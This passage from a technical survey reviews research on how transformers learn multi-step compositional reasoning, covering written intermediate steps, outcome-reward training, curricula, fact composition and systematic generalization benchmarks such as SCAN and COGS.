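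Wies and colleagues trained a standard transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model. On 32-bit inputs, it learned nothing in more than two million training steps when given only the final answers, but it learned the task easily when also given the intermediate results. Intermediate results also help with ordinary arithmetic. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment by Nye and others in which accuracy on eight-digit addition rose from about 35% to over 99% once the training data included the intermediate calculations.

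Kim and Suzuki proved a stronger result for their one-layer transformer. With somewhat more than d² examples and the right learning rate, it learns any parity whose number of secret bits is a power of two in a single gradient step. The model's attention depends only on position, and the function that turns an average into a parity is built in, so the model only has to learn which positions to attend to.

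They also proved a lower bound for learners that see only the answers, but the guaranteed gap is modest when the data are limited. If the number of examples exceeds d^(11 + ε), for some small ε > 0, such a learner needs more than roughly d^(ε/4) updates, while the transformer that sees the steps needs only one. Their proof of an exponential gap requires exponentially many examples. Both bounds assume that an adversary can choose the small errors in the gradients.

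In a second theorem, the transformer generates its own steps during training, and the loss still compares them with the correct ones. This is harder because a wrong early result distorts the gradients for everything after it. Kim and Suzuki added a filter that blanks out later results until the earlier level is informative, and they rounded the weights to whole numbers. The transformer then learns one level of the tree per update, so it needs log2 k updates for k secret bits.

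The experiments compared these methods on 64-bit inputs with 32 secret bits and 100,000 examples. The model trained only on answers stayed at chance. A model that generated its own steps without the filter got better at the steps, but its final answers never beat chance. The models trained with teacher forcing or with the filter fully solved the task.

Hidden parity is therefore not a fundamental limit, since the test for one allows better training signals. But the labels in these experiments reveal much of the answer. The label of the first pair matches only one of the 120 possible pairs, so it identifies two secret bits, and whoever writes the labels must already know the whole subset. This requirement is an obstacle for problems that nobody has solved, though not for arithmetic, where people know the procedure.

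### Taking the written steps away

A network trained with written steps can also learn to do without them. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Huang, Zhu and colleagues proved this for parity, using a transformer with log2 k layers, one for each level of the tree. In the first stage, the training data include all the steps, and the first layer learns the pair results. The trainer then replaces the written pair results with zeros, and the second layer learns the next level from the first layer's internal values. After log2 k stages, only the final answer is left to predict, and the network computes it in a single pass. Each stage takes one gradient step and somewhat more than n² fresh examples, where n is the number of input bits.

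To keep trained layers from changing, the proof uses a curve that is flat at the correct averages. A trained layer therefore gets a tiny gradient, which rounding reduces to zero. The architecture also has much of the tree built in, because the design fixes which layer handles which level and training adjusts only the attention.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 30-bit inputs with 16 secret bits and four layers. After 2,000 updates on batches of 500, the network answered every test input correctly, and each layer attended to exactly the two values it had to combine. Networks trained only on answers had stalled at about this size. So weights that solve the task in one pass exist, and gradient descent can reach them if written steps guide the training. With a language model, the trainer has no ready-made tree for deciding which steps to remove first, although gradual removal has also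 worked for multiplication.

These proofs concern a hidden subset of bits. For the parity of all T input bits, the natural steps are running results, each combining the previous result with the next bit. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives an upper bound on the error rate on new inputs that grows in proportion to T with written steps and exponentially without them. The bound depends on the size of the weights and on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights shift slightly. Each written step is a function of two bits, which needs only small weights and has a fairly flat loss around them. Without written steps, the model has to compute a function of all T bits, whose output flips with every additional 1 in the input.

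This is weaker evidence than the training theorems. Lintilhac and Shaikh assume that the learner fits all the training data, with weights no larger and a loss no sharper than those of a network they built by hand. They do not prove that gradient descent meets this condition. The networks they trained met it by a factor of about 100, but only on targets built from parities of up to five bits, the largest for which training converged. Also, a large upper bound on the error of the version without steps does not prove that the error itself is large.

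### When only the answer earns a reward

Often nobody can supply the steps. With outcome reward, the model writes its own chain of thought, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. A chain can contain errors and still end in the right answer, and the reward does not identify which steps led to it.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed this with a simplified model. The model already has a fixed set of operations, such as "copy the last symbol", and training changes only how likely it is to choose each operation at each step. For a given operation at a given step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

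ρ = P(correct answer, if the model chooses the operation) / P(correct answer, if it does not)

On average, training makes the operation more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. In their exact formula, the update is proportional to the operation's share among successful attempts minus its share among all attempts.

In their two-step example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model then writes two symbols, each a 1 or a 2. The checker accepts "1, 1" after either prompt and "2, 2" only after the prompt 1, so always writing 1 succeeds every time and always writing 2 succeeds half the time. The model's choices depend only on the step, not on the prompt. At each step, it initially writes 1 with probability p.

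If the first symbol is 1, the answer is correct when the second is also 1, which has probability p. If the first symbol is 2, the answer is correct when the second is 2 and the prompt was 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for writing 1 is therefore 2p/(1 − p) at the first step and, by symmetry, at the second.

If p is 0.5, the ratio is 2. Two thirds of the successful attempts contain 1s, so training raises p until it reaches 1. If p is 0.2, the ratio is 0.5. A correct answer comes from "1, 1" in 4% of attempts and from "2, 2" in 32%, so only a ninth of the successes contain 1s. Training lowers p, and the model ends up always writing 2, with an accuracy of 50%. The threshold between the two outcomes is p = 1/3. In both cases the model can write the right answer from the start, and the only difference is how often it does so.

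This trap depends on how training weights the prompts. Few successes come from the prompt 2, because only "1, 1" solves it. If the trainer kept sampling answers to each prompt until one succeeded, half of the successes would come from the prompt 2. Those answers would all consist of 1s, and p would rise from any starting point above zero.

### Fast, slow and hidden costs

Barzilai and colleagues also proved when outcome reward finds the right composition. The right operation must have a ratio of at least 1 + α at every step, for some α > 0, and every wrong operation must have a ratio below 1. This has to hold for the initial model and for all models at least as likely to choose the right operations. The accuracy then reaches 1 − ε after a number of updates proportional to

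(1 + 1/α) × S² × log(S/m) / m²

Here S is the number of steps, and m is the smaller of ε and the lowest initial probability, across the steps, of choosing the right operation. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of updates. A weak starting model also slows training, which takes more than 100 times as long if m falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

The condition holds if each error lowers the chance of success by a constant factor. For example, if a model recovers from any given wrong step half the time, choosing the right operation makes success twice as likely as choosing a wrong one, so the ratio is 2 however long the chain is.

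On parity, however, outcome reward runs into the same obstacle as ordinary training on answers. Suppose the model goes through d bits and decides whether to include each one in the running parity, starting with random choices. The right decision about one bit helps only if the other d − 1 decisions are right, because otherwise the answer is correct half the time anyway. The ratio is therefore 1 + 1/2^(d−1). For 30 bits, it exceeds 1 by about two billionths, and the bound on the number of updates becomes exponential in d.

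The quadratic bound counts updates, but each update uses only successful attempts, and the bound leaves out the work of finding them. If a model chooses the right operation half the time and recovers from half of its errors, each step multiplies the chance of success by 0.75. About one attempt in 315 succeeds at 20 steps, but only one in 1.8 million at 50.

A curriculum can avoid this search. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a method that shows the model most of a correct solution, rewards it for finishing the rest, and reveals less as the model improves. The test task has 16 steps, and at each one the model writes an arbitrary bit followed by the parity of everything so far. A random output has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being valid, whereas a model that only has to complete the last step succeeds about half the time.

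A language model with about one billion weights, trained on 1,024 examples of this task, learned only the output format from demonstrations followed by outcome reward. It learned the whole task in under 700 iterations when trained with partly revealed solutions. This method still requires someone to supply solutions, but far fewer than learning from demonstrations alone.

### Does reward only sharpen what is there?

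Barzilai and colleagues assume that reward training only redistributes probability among existing skills. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for this view. It compares language models before and after training with outcome reward, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models were better at k = 1, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version.

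In one training run, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Nearly all the problems the trained model could solve were ones the original could also solve, and the original assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Lucky guesses do not explain the result, since the researchers found a valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 very hard school problems that an original model solved at least once. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, which is a form of step supervision, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts and gave the student reasoning it did not have before.

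Whether a gain in reliability counts as a new ability depends on the length of the problem. Suppose a model gets each step right 60% of the time, and reward training raises this to 95%. On a ten-step problem, its success rate per attempt goes from 0.6% to 60%. The original model would still solve the problem within 256 attempts 79% of the time, so pass@256 would rise little. On a 50-step problem, the success rate per attempt goes from about 8 in a trillion to 7.7%. The original model could not solve this problem in any feasible number of attempts, even though training only made each step more reliable. The results of Yue and colleagues therefore do not rule out large gains on long problems. Yue and colleagues also tested only open models with at most 32 billion weights, and they leave open whether much more reward training would take a model beyond the abilities it started with.

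### New compositions in Countdown

A better test is whether a model learns to combine operations in ways that never appeared in its reward training. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number puzzle Countdown, where the player must reach a target using each given number once. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Every solution has a tree structure, so the researchers could track which structures a model had learned.

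The usual way of generating such puzzles strongly favours simple sums. There are 120 ways to generate the pattern A + B + C + D but only one to generate A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues therefore chose the pattern first and then the numbers, so that all patterns were about equally common.

They trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on puzzles with three or four numbers, using outcome reward plus a small reward for correct formatting. In one experiment they removed from training every puzzle with the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions. The 1.5-billion-weight model learned to solve these puzzles anyway, first the three-number pattern and then the longer ones. Before reward training, the model could already write such expressions but very rarely did so for the right puzzles, even with 512 times as many attempts. Reward training added the ability to recognise when the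 pattern applies.

The models also solved puzzles larger than any in training. Given 32 attempts, they solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number ones. Among puzzles of the same size, accuracy varied widely with the shape of the solution. The table gives, for each shape, the share of the models' four-number expressions that were correct.

| Last operation and shape | Example | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
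|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division, balanced | (A + B) / (C − D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division, complex part first | (A × B + C) / D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division, complex part last | A / (B − C/D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |
| Subtraction, balanced | A × B − C/D | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction, complex part first | (A + B) × C − D | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction, complex part last | A − B / (C + D) | 73% | 76% | 86% |

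A balanced solution with four numbers has only two levels of operations, the same as any solution with three numbers. Other four-number solutions have three levels. Park and colleagues conclude that structure, not length, is the main source of difficulty. Their data support this for puzzles of equal size, but structure and length are hard to separate across puzzles of different sizes, because solutions with five numbers always have at least three levels.

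When the complex part comes last, the model has to write "A / (" before it has worked out what belongs in the brackets. Judging by the task-advantage ratio, reward probably teaches this slowly because the opening leads to reward only if the model completes the brackets correctly. Early in training it seldom can, so choosing the opening brings little advantage. Models trained on demonstrations learned the shapes in a different order, which indicates that the difficulty comes from learning by reward and not from the puzzles. The gap narrows in larger models, and for subtraction it disappears at 7 billion weights.

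### Why the experiments disagree

Other experiments on composition have had mixed results. Barzilai and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Lifan Yuan and others and by Wu and others, in which reward training taught language models to combine skills they had learned earlier. In the mathematics experiments of *OMEGA* (2025), however, models trained by reward on two separate skills failed in almost all cases on problems that needed both, even though they often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill.

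The two findings are compatible if models learn to combine skills only when they are rewarded for combining them. In the failed *OMEGA* tests, training included no problems that required both skills, so the model was never rewarded for using them together. Similarly, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills did not reliably prepare models for the combined tasks.

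Rewarding the composition is not always enough either. The problems in *Select and Improve* (2026) are chains of calculations in a finite number system, each using the result of the one before. Reward training on chains of three to five calculations worked well if the model had first seen demonstrations with two. If it had seen only single calculations, the same training brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately. The paper notes that this result is in tension with the findings of Lifan Yuan and others.

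A likely explanation is the starting probability in Barzilai and colleagues' theorem. A model trained only on single calculations almost never chains them, so it produces almost no successful attempts for the reward to reinforce. A large language model has been trained on many kinds of multi-step reasoning in ordinary text, and may chain skills often enough for reward training to get started. In *Select and Improve*, two-part demonstrations were enough to get it started, and reward training then extended the skill to chains longer than any demonstrated.

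## Following a chain of links

From "a implies b" and "b implies c" we can infer "a implies c". Given a longer list of implications, we can find out whether a implies z by looking for a path of links from a to z. Each step of the search is trivial. Training is difficult because the answer may depend on the whole path, so learning to follow only a short piece of it wouldn't help the model answer.

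### Why three links reveal nothing

Abbe and colleagues' ring task isolates this difficulty. With n = 4, the task has eight randomly named points joined by eight links. The links form either one ring of eight, with the two marked points on opposite sides, or two rings of four, with a marked point in each.

A learner that looks at three links at a time can choose among 56 sets. In the single ring, 8 of these sets form a chain of three links, 32 form a chain of two plus a separate link, and 16 consist of three separate links. The counts are the same in the two small rings. The marked points don't help distinguish the two cases, because no set of three links joins them in either one.

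The two cases can be told apart only by looking at four or more links together. Four links can close into a ring only if there are two rings, and they can form an open chain only if there is one. But just 2 of the 70 possible sets of four links close into a ring in the two-ring case, and 8 of the 70 form an open chain in the one-ring case. With n = 12, only 24 of the 2.7 million sets of 12 links in the single ring form an open chain. This fits the training results, in which the number of steps needed rose steeply with n for the 10-million-weight model, which failed from n = 7, and for models with 25 and 85 million weights.

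Abbe and colleagues generalise the idea with a measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number k of input positions that, together with a count of how often each symbol occurs in the whole input, carry a usable amount of information about the answer:

I(X[S], P; Y) ≥ 1/n^c, for some set S of k positions and some constant c

Here X[S] stands for the symbols at those positions, P for the counts and Y for the answer. I is the mutual information, which is 0 if the answer is independent of everything else in the expression and 1 bit if everything else determines an answer that is equally likely to be yes or no. The requirement is weak because the information may shrink as n grows, as long as it shrinks no faster than a fixed power of n.

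The ring task has globality at least n. The parity of k secret bits has globality k, as long as k is at most half the total number of bits. For the parity of all the bits, the counts of 0s and 1s alone give the answer. Path tasks on random graphs have low globality, because a point with many links is usually connected to most others.

### What is proved about the rings

The conjecture that transformers efficiently learn exactly the tasks with constant globality covers every kind of input, but the proof covers only one variant of the ring task. This variant has three marked points and either one ring of 3n points or three rings of n. The points lie on n levels of three points, and three links lead from each level to the next, with the last level leading back to the first. Following the links from a marked point once around all the levels leads back to the same point if there are three rings,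 and to a different marked point if there is one.

Suppose a learner has all the links except the three between one pair of levels. The missing links can be arranged in three ways, one of which gives three rings while the other two give a single ring. The task generator also produces a single ring two thirds of the time, so the links the learner has don't help it predict the answer.

The proof assumes a transformer of polynomial size with Gaussian random starting weights, in which every position can attend to every other. It also assumes that training uses gradients averaged over all inputs or over very large batches, with some noise or rounding. The proof does not cover SGD on small batches or the left-to-right attention of most language models. Abbe and colleagues expect left-to-right attention to make some tasks of higher globality learnable. Only the conjecture covers the original two-ring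 task.

### Scratchpads with and without guidance

Abbe and colleagues call a space for intermediate steps a scratchpad. They proved, for the same variant and under similar assumptions, that a scratchpad does not remove the barrier if training checks only the final answer. The model could use the scratchpad to trace the path, but notes on the first few links do not improve the answer until the rest of the path is there too, so training does not favor such notes over useless ones.

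With an "educated" scratchpad, the training data include the path itself. If the links are a>x, x>q and q>a, plus a separate ring, the model learns to write a>x>q>a and then 0, because the path returns to a without meeting the other marked point. The globality of this version is 3 for every n, because the model only needs to compare the current point with the two ends of a link to find the next point. The transformer learned this version easily.

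But the model had not learned a procedure that works for any number of steps. When Abbe and colleagues trained it on graphs with 24 points and paths of 6 links, it soon solved all of those but failed on paths of 12 links in graphs of the same size. This may be because a model that can see all its earlier notes learns how many there usually are.

Their remedy is the "inductive" scratchpad, which hides all the notes except the latest one and renumbers the positions, so that every step looks like the first. The model then learns a single rule that turns the question and the current state into the next state. With this change, the model also solved the paths of 12 links. On parity, models trained on up to 30 bits handled 50 to 55. On addition, the gain depended on how the numbers were written. With random gaps between the digits, models trained on 10 digits handled 18. With a less natural format,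 which adds random symbols and shifts the numbers along after each step, models trained on 4 digits handled 26. In each case, people had decided what counted as a state and when the model should forget the old ones.

Hiding the old notes is not always necessary. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer that updates a variable through a list of operations and writes down its value each time. They proved that gradient descent on short lists can produce a model that solves much longer ones, if exactly one operation leads from any value to any other, as with rotations of a dial. For arbitrary reorderings of five or more items, which include the cups problem, they guarantee success only on lists longer by a constant factor. But the model can then train on its own solutions to those longer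 lists and repeat the process. In their experiments, a model that had learned from correct solutions of length 5 then labeled its own training data at lengths 10, 20 and 40.

### Doubling the number of hops

A model can also learn long chains without writing out intermediate steps, if its training data includes short ones. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved this for a task that combines facts in the question with facts the model has to memorise. In their everyday example, the question gives the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the model must work out which day John plays. To do so, it needs to have memorised that a quarterback plays football.

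In the formal task, an item x takes one of N values and passes through k stages. Each stage applies a hidden permutation π, which is the same in every example, and then a permutation σ, which the input spells out:

answer = σk(πk( … σ2(π2(σ1(π1(x)))) … ))

The learner has to discover the k hidden permutations, and about kN log N examples contain enough information to do so, which is roughly 130 for 16 stages and 5 values. But σ is random at every stage and can send an item anywhere, so any statistic that ignores even one of the k listed permutations is uncorrelated with the answer. Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that a statistical query learner trained only on answers to k-stage questions needs either N^Ω(k) queries or averages accurate to within N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) means at least some constant times k. An average over m examples has an error of about 1/√m, so a learner with a feasible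 number of queries needs N^Ω(k) examples.

A curriculum reduces this to a polynomial number, roughly k^4 × N^6. Training starts with questions about single stages. For an item j at stage i, the answer is σi(πi(j)), and the input lists σi(m) for every m. Of these entries, only the one for m = πi(j) always matches the answer. The average gradient therefore directs the first layer's attention to that entry, so the layer learns the hidden permutation.

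The next questions span two stages. By now, the first layer holds the result of each individual stage for every item. To follow an item through stages 1 and 2, the second layer finds which item stage 1 leads to, looks up that item's entry for stage 2, and copies the result. The third layer combines two two-stage results into a four-stage result, the fourth reaches eight stages, and the fifth reaches sixteen. A chain of k stages therefore needs only log2 k + 1 layers, and each layer has to learn only one lookup in the results of the layer below.

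Training also works when questions of all lengths are mixed, because the layers still learn one after another. Until the layer below it is trained, a layer receives nearly uniform values, so its gradient is close to zero. A five-layer network learned 16 stages with the curriculum, and a four-layer network learned 8 from mixed data. Both networks had a structure designed for the task, with some weights fixed in advance. A standard transformer learned four stages from 100,000 mixed examples with one, two and four stages, but learned nothing from four-stage questions alone.

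### Examples beyond the network's reach

Hard examples can also teach the wrong function. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict which points of a random 20-point graph are connected. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs but almost always wrong on graphs made of two separate ten-point chains.

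The model that failed could have represented a correct solution. Suppose each point already records which points lie within r links of it. In one layer, it can attend to any point whose recorded region overlaps its own, up to 2r links away, and copy that point's region, which extends another r links. Each layer therefore triples the reach, and two layers cover 9 links, the full length of a ten-point chain. Ye and colleagues proved that 3^L is the limit for L layers in a simplified transformer with non-negative weights, and found the same limit in a standard transformer with two layers.

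The random training graphs, however, included paths longer than 9 links. The two ends of such a path are connected, but the network cannot trace the path between them. It can lower its error on these pairs only by guessing from how many links each point has, so the gradient strengthens that shortcut. Once the researchers removed the graphs with overlong paths, the same kind of transformer learned a method that also worked on the two chains. Leaving in a few overlong paths did no harm, but removing too many paths did. A one-layer network that could trace up to 3 links did not generalize to paths of 3 when it trained only on paths of up to 2.

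Here the data determined whether gradient descent found the rule or the shortcut, and less data gave the better result. The remedy needs graphs with both short and long paths. In the ring task every path has length n, so there are no easy cases. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports a similar contrast, with near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalisation on separate chains.

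### The birthplace of Obama's wife

For many questions people ask language models, the prompt contains none of the links. To name the birthplace of Obama's wife, a model has to recall who she is and then where she was born. Many models can state both facts but still get the combined question wrong when they have to answer immediately.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this with invented facts. They generated 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on two-step combinations of facts drawn from 95% of the total. The other 5% appeared only individually. They then tested the model on new combinations, both within the 95% and within the reserved 5%.

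The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered at most 9% of the new combinations of facts from the 95%. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy on these combinations rose to almost 100%. Such a rise long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. The network still had no success on the reserved facts after 2 million steps.

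The researchers traced both results to where the network stored its facts. After the late rise, the lower layers looked up the first fact and produced the middle entity (Obama's wife), and the upper layers looked up the second fact. Since information flows only upwards, the upper layers need their own copy of every fact they look up. Storing two copies of 40,000 facts takes at most 80,000 entries, while memorising the training combinations takes over 300,000. Training also penalised large weights, which favours the smaller solution in the long run. But nothing in training rewarded storing a second copy of a reserved fact, because no training question used a reserved fact as its second fact.

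The same network did generalise to reserved facts when it had to compare two entities, for example by age. It can look up both ages at once in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. The failure therefore depends on the lookups happening in sequence and on each layer having its own weights. Sharing weights across layers, so that one copy serves both lookups, improved the results on reserved facts.

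*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) re-examined the late rise in accuracy in transformers that share weights. These networks learned to combine reserved facts after about a million steps. When the training data also paired each reserved fact with other facts, in both first and second place, the networks reached the same solution by the same internal route within 300,000 steps. The extra training had only made up for combinations missing from the data. When the added pairs had the reserved facts only in second place, accuracy showed a similar late rise, but the network did not pass through the middle entity at all.

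He, Zhang and colleagues then taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts. The networks could often use a new fact as the first step of a combination, but when the second step needed one, they failed even though they had found the right middle entity. This is close to the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted, since someone who knows a fact can normally use it in either step. Shared weights are also not always enough for reserved facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested questions whose middle entity appeared in no training combination. A standard transformer and one that runs its layers twice both answered almost none. Two of three designs that pass the middle entity to the second run as a token answered nearly all, but only when trained on answers alone. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy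 rose and then fell.

Large language models can sometimes combine two facts without writing out the steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and two other models invented facts about who married whom and where each spouse was born. All four recalled the individual facts and combined them well when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they didn't. Forcing one of the models to store the first fact in lower layers than the second did not help, so storage order cannot be the whole explanation. Models could combine facts without writing out the steps if the two had appeared in the same document, or if one was a real fact from the original training.

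Accuracy improves slowly with scale. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% on a simple two-step question without written steps. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the question removed most of their advantage over guessing. Written steps remove the problem because the middle entity becomes part of the input, and the model can then look up the second fact with the same weights it uses for any other fact. The limit therefore applies to what ordinary training achieves within a single pass.

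### Are syllogisms out of reach?

In *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) make the much broader claim that no amount of training data can bring a system to symbolic-level reasoning. They define this as recognising every valid form of classical syllogism and constructing a counterexample to every invalid one. Of the 256 forms, 24 are valid, including "all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are Z". They have built a neural network that reaches this level without training data by arranging spheres in space.

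They give two reasons. The first is that training data do not separate the valid forms. From "all A are B" and "all B are C", both "all A are C" and "some A are C" follow, but a language model's probabilities for the next word must sum to 1, so it cannot give 100% to both "all" and "some". The second is that a system trained to go straight from premises to conclusion has conflicting tasks. Filling in missing parts helps it recognise its input, but it must not add anything when it reasons from that input. Their image-based system, Euler Net, sometimes completed half circles and drew conclusions from circles that were not in the input.

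The point about probabilities is mistaken because choosing the next word is different from judging whether a conclusion is valid. A model that gives "all" and "some" 50% each can still answer yes, with near certainty, when asked about each conclusion separately. In their own test of GPT-5, Dong and colleagues asked about the forms one at a time. Across four ways of wording the terms, the model judged 98% to 100% of them correctly. Its explanations were less reliable. With each wording, 15 to 25 of its 256 verdicts were correct but had a wrong explanation.

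Dong and colleagues conclude from the perfect score that improvement must stop, because 100% accuracy ends the learning process. But a test score does not end training, and even perfect accuracy on the training data need not end it. The usual loss still has a nonzero gradient as long as the right answer has a probability below 1, and Wang, Yue and colleagues' network learned to combine facts long after it had fitted its data. The trend across GPT models also gives little support to a ceiling, since the best share of forms with both a correct verdict and a correct explanation rose from 46.9% for GPT-3.5 to 82.4% for GPT-4o and 93.4% for GPT-5.

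Euler Net is better evidence for a narrower claim. It scored 99.8% on its standard test but 56% on randomly placed circles. Repeated training on its own errors raised this to 97.8%, but new kinds of incomplete drawing could still cause mistakes. These failures show a weakness in learning a direct mapping from premises to conclusions, the kind of training their argument covers. They dismiss chain of thought and fine-tuning in one sentence, saying that these help with long chains but not with a single step, and they do not analyse step supervision or outcome reward. Yet a program can easily check a proposed counterexample, so training could reward correct ones directly.

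*Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, 2026) provides a more informative test. It fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to pick out, from about 40 statements with made-up words, the ones needed to prove a conclusion. Without the longest chains in its training data, the model solved 82% of them, against 83% for a model trained on all lengths. Without the shortest chains, it solved only 76% of those, against 98%. Some of the wrong answers contained a valid proof plus unneeded statements, and accepting these raises the 76% by 9 points. The rest of the gap is hard to explain if the model learned a general rule for chaining statements, since a rule that proves a conclusion from eight links should also prove one from two.

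## SCAN and its successors: new combinations of familiar words

The best-known test of whether networks lack systematicity, as Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted, comes from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). It introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions that carry it out:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
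| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

"Around" means turning in the given direction and then acting, four times. "Opposite" means turning twice before acting, and "x after y" means doing y first. A few such rules determine the actions for every command.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the standard for machine translation, in 180 configurations. Trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network carried out 99.8% of the others correctly. Training on 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy. But when the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48, the best accuracy was 20.8%. In another test, the training data contained "jump" only by itself, alongside all the combinations of the other verbs. The best network carried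 out 1.2% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words. In every experiment, the best networks had learned at least 95% of their training commands, so the problem was generalisation.

Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks had not extracted rules. Someone who knows that "x twice" means doing x two times needs only the meaning of "jump" to understand "jump twice". A network can do well on the random split without such a rule. For example, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was new to the network, but each half appeared in 83 training commands. Adding commands combining "jump" with other words to the training data helped only gradually. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%.

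A network that had seen the command "turn left" only by itself reached 90% accuracy on commands that combined it with others, probably because many other commands also involve a left turn. Even so, it failed on "jump right and turn left", although it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice".

### New words and new structures

The "jump" result may reflect how the network learns words more than how it combines them. Nothing in the training data showed that "jump" behaves like "run", and the network's internal states for the two words had a similarity of only 0.15, compared with 0.73 for "run" and "look". *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) therefore tested new combinations of words that the network had seen in many contexts.

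The networks could transfer "around right" from one verb to another but could not work out the phrase from its two words. When training included "around right" with every verb except "jump", accuracy on "jump around right" commands was 98%. When training included no verb with "around right", accuracy was 2.5%, although the network had seen "around left" and "right" many times. Length can't fully explain this failure, because a network that had never seen a verb directly followed by "right" reached only 23% accuracy on short commands such as "jump right". Training examples of "around right" with a single verb were enough for near-perfect accuracy with the others.

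COGS, which Kim and Linzen introduced in 2020, tests how well models translate English sentences into logical forms. Some of its tests are lexical and put a familiar word in a new role. "Hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Others are structural. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, but the test also uses such phrases as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of the kinds seen in training but only 16% to 35% on the generalisation tests, and the structural tests were the hardest.

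### Settings, prompts and invented grammars

Part of the gap came from how researchers trained the networks. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised a transformer's accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81% by rescaling the numbers that represent words, encoding relative instead of absolute positions, and continuing to train after accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence had stopped improving. None of these changes adds any knowledge of grammar, so they remove much of the objection based on lexical tests. They do less to answer the objection based on structural tests, because 18 of the 21 kinds of test in COGS are lexical and a model could score 86% while failing every structural one. On SCAN, relative positions gave perfect accuracy on long commands, but only once the training data included sequences of up to 26 actions instead of 22.

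A large language model can also solve SCAN without further training. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and others gave an OpenAI model examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones. The model then translated the shorter commands in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. With 14 worked translations, it reached at least 99% on the length split, compared with 16% for the same model with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Memory of SCAN from the model's original training can't explain this difference. But the prompt showed the model where to divide commands, and a short script expanded the model's shorthand for repeated actions. The experiment shows that a trained network can apply a demonstrated rule to longer inputs, but not that a network would find the rule from ordinary examples.

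In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a network on episodes that each used a different invented grammar. In each episode, the network receives a few instructions in nonsense words with the correct outputs, then has to follow new instructions in the same grammar. In ordinary training, "jump" always means the same thing, so the network can store its meaning in the weights. Storing meanings doesn't help here because they change between episodes. To reduce its error, the network has to work them out from the examples and recombine them.

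They gave puzzles of this kind to 25 people, whose answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time. A standard transformer did about as well. It also made similar mistakes, though partly because its training episodes included such mistakes. When they applied the method to SCAN by shuffling the meanings of its words, the error rate on the new-verb test fell below 1%.

This result counters the claim that a standard network can't behave systematically, since gradient descent found all the weights and the architecture contained no symbolic rules. But the researchers supplied structure through the data by writing the program that generated the grammars, and the network was systematic only in the respects that varied between episodes. It still failed on SCAN's longer sequences and on the structural tests in COGS.

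### More kinds of word, more kinds of phrase

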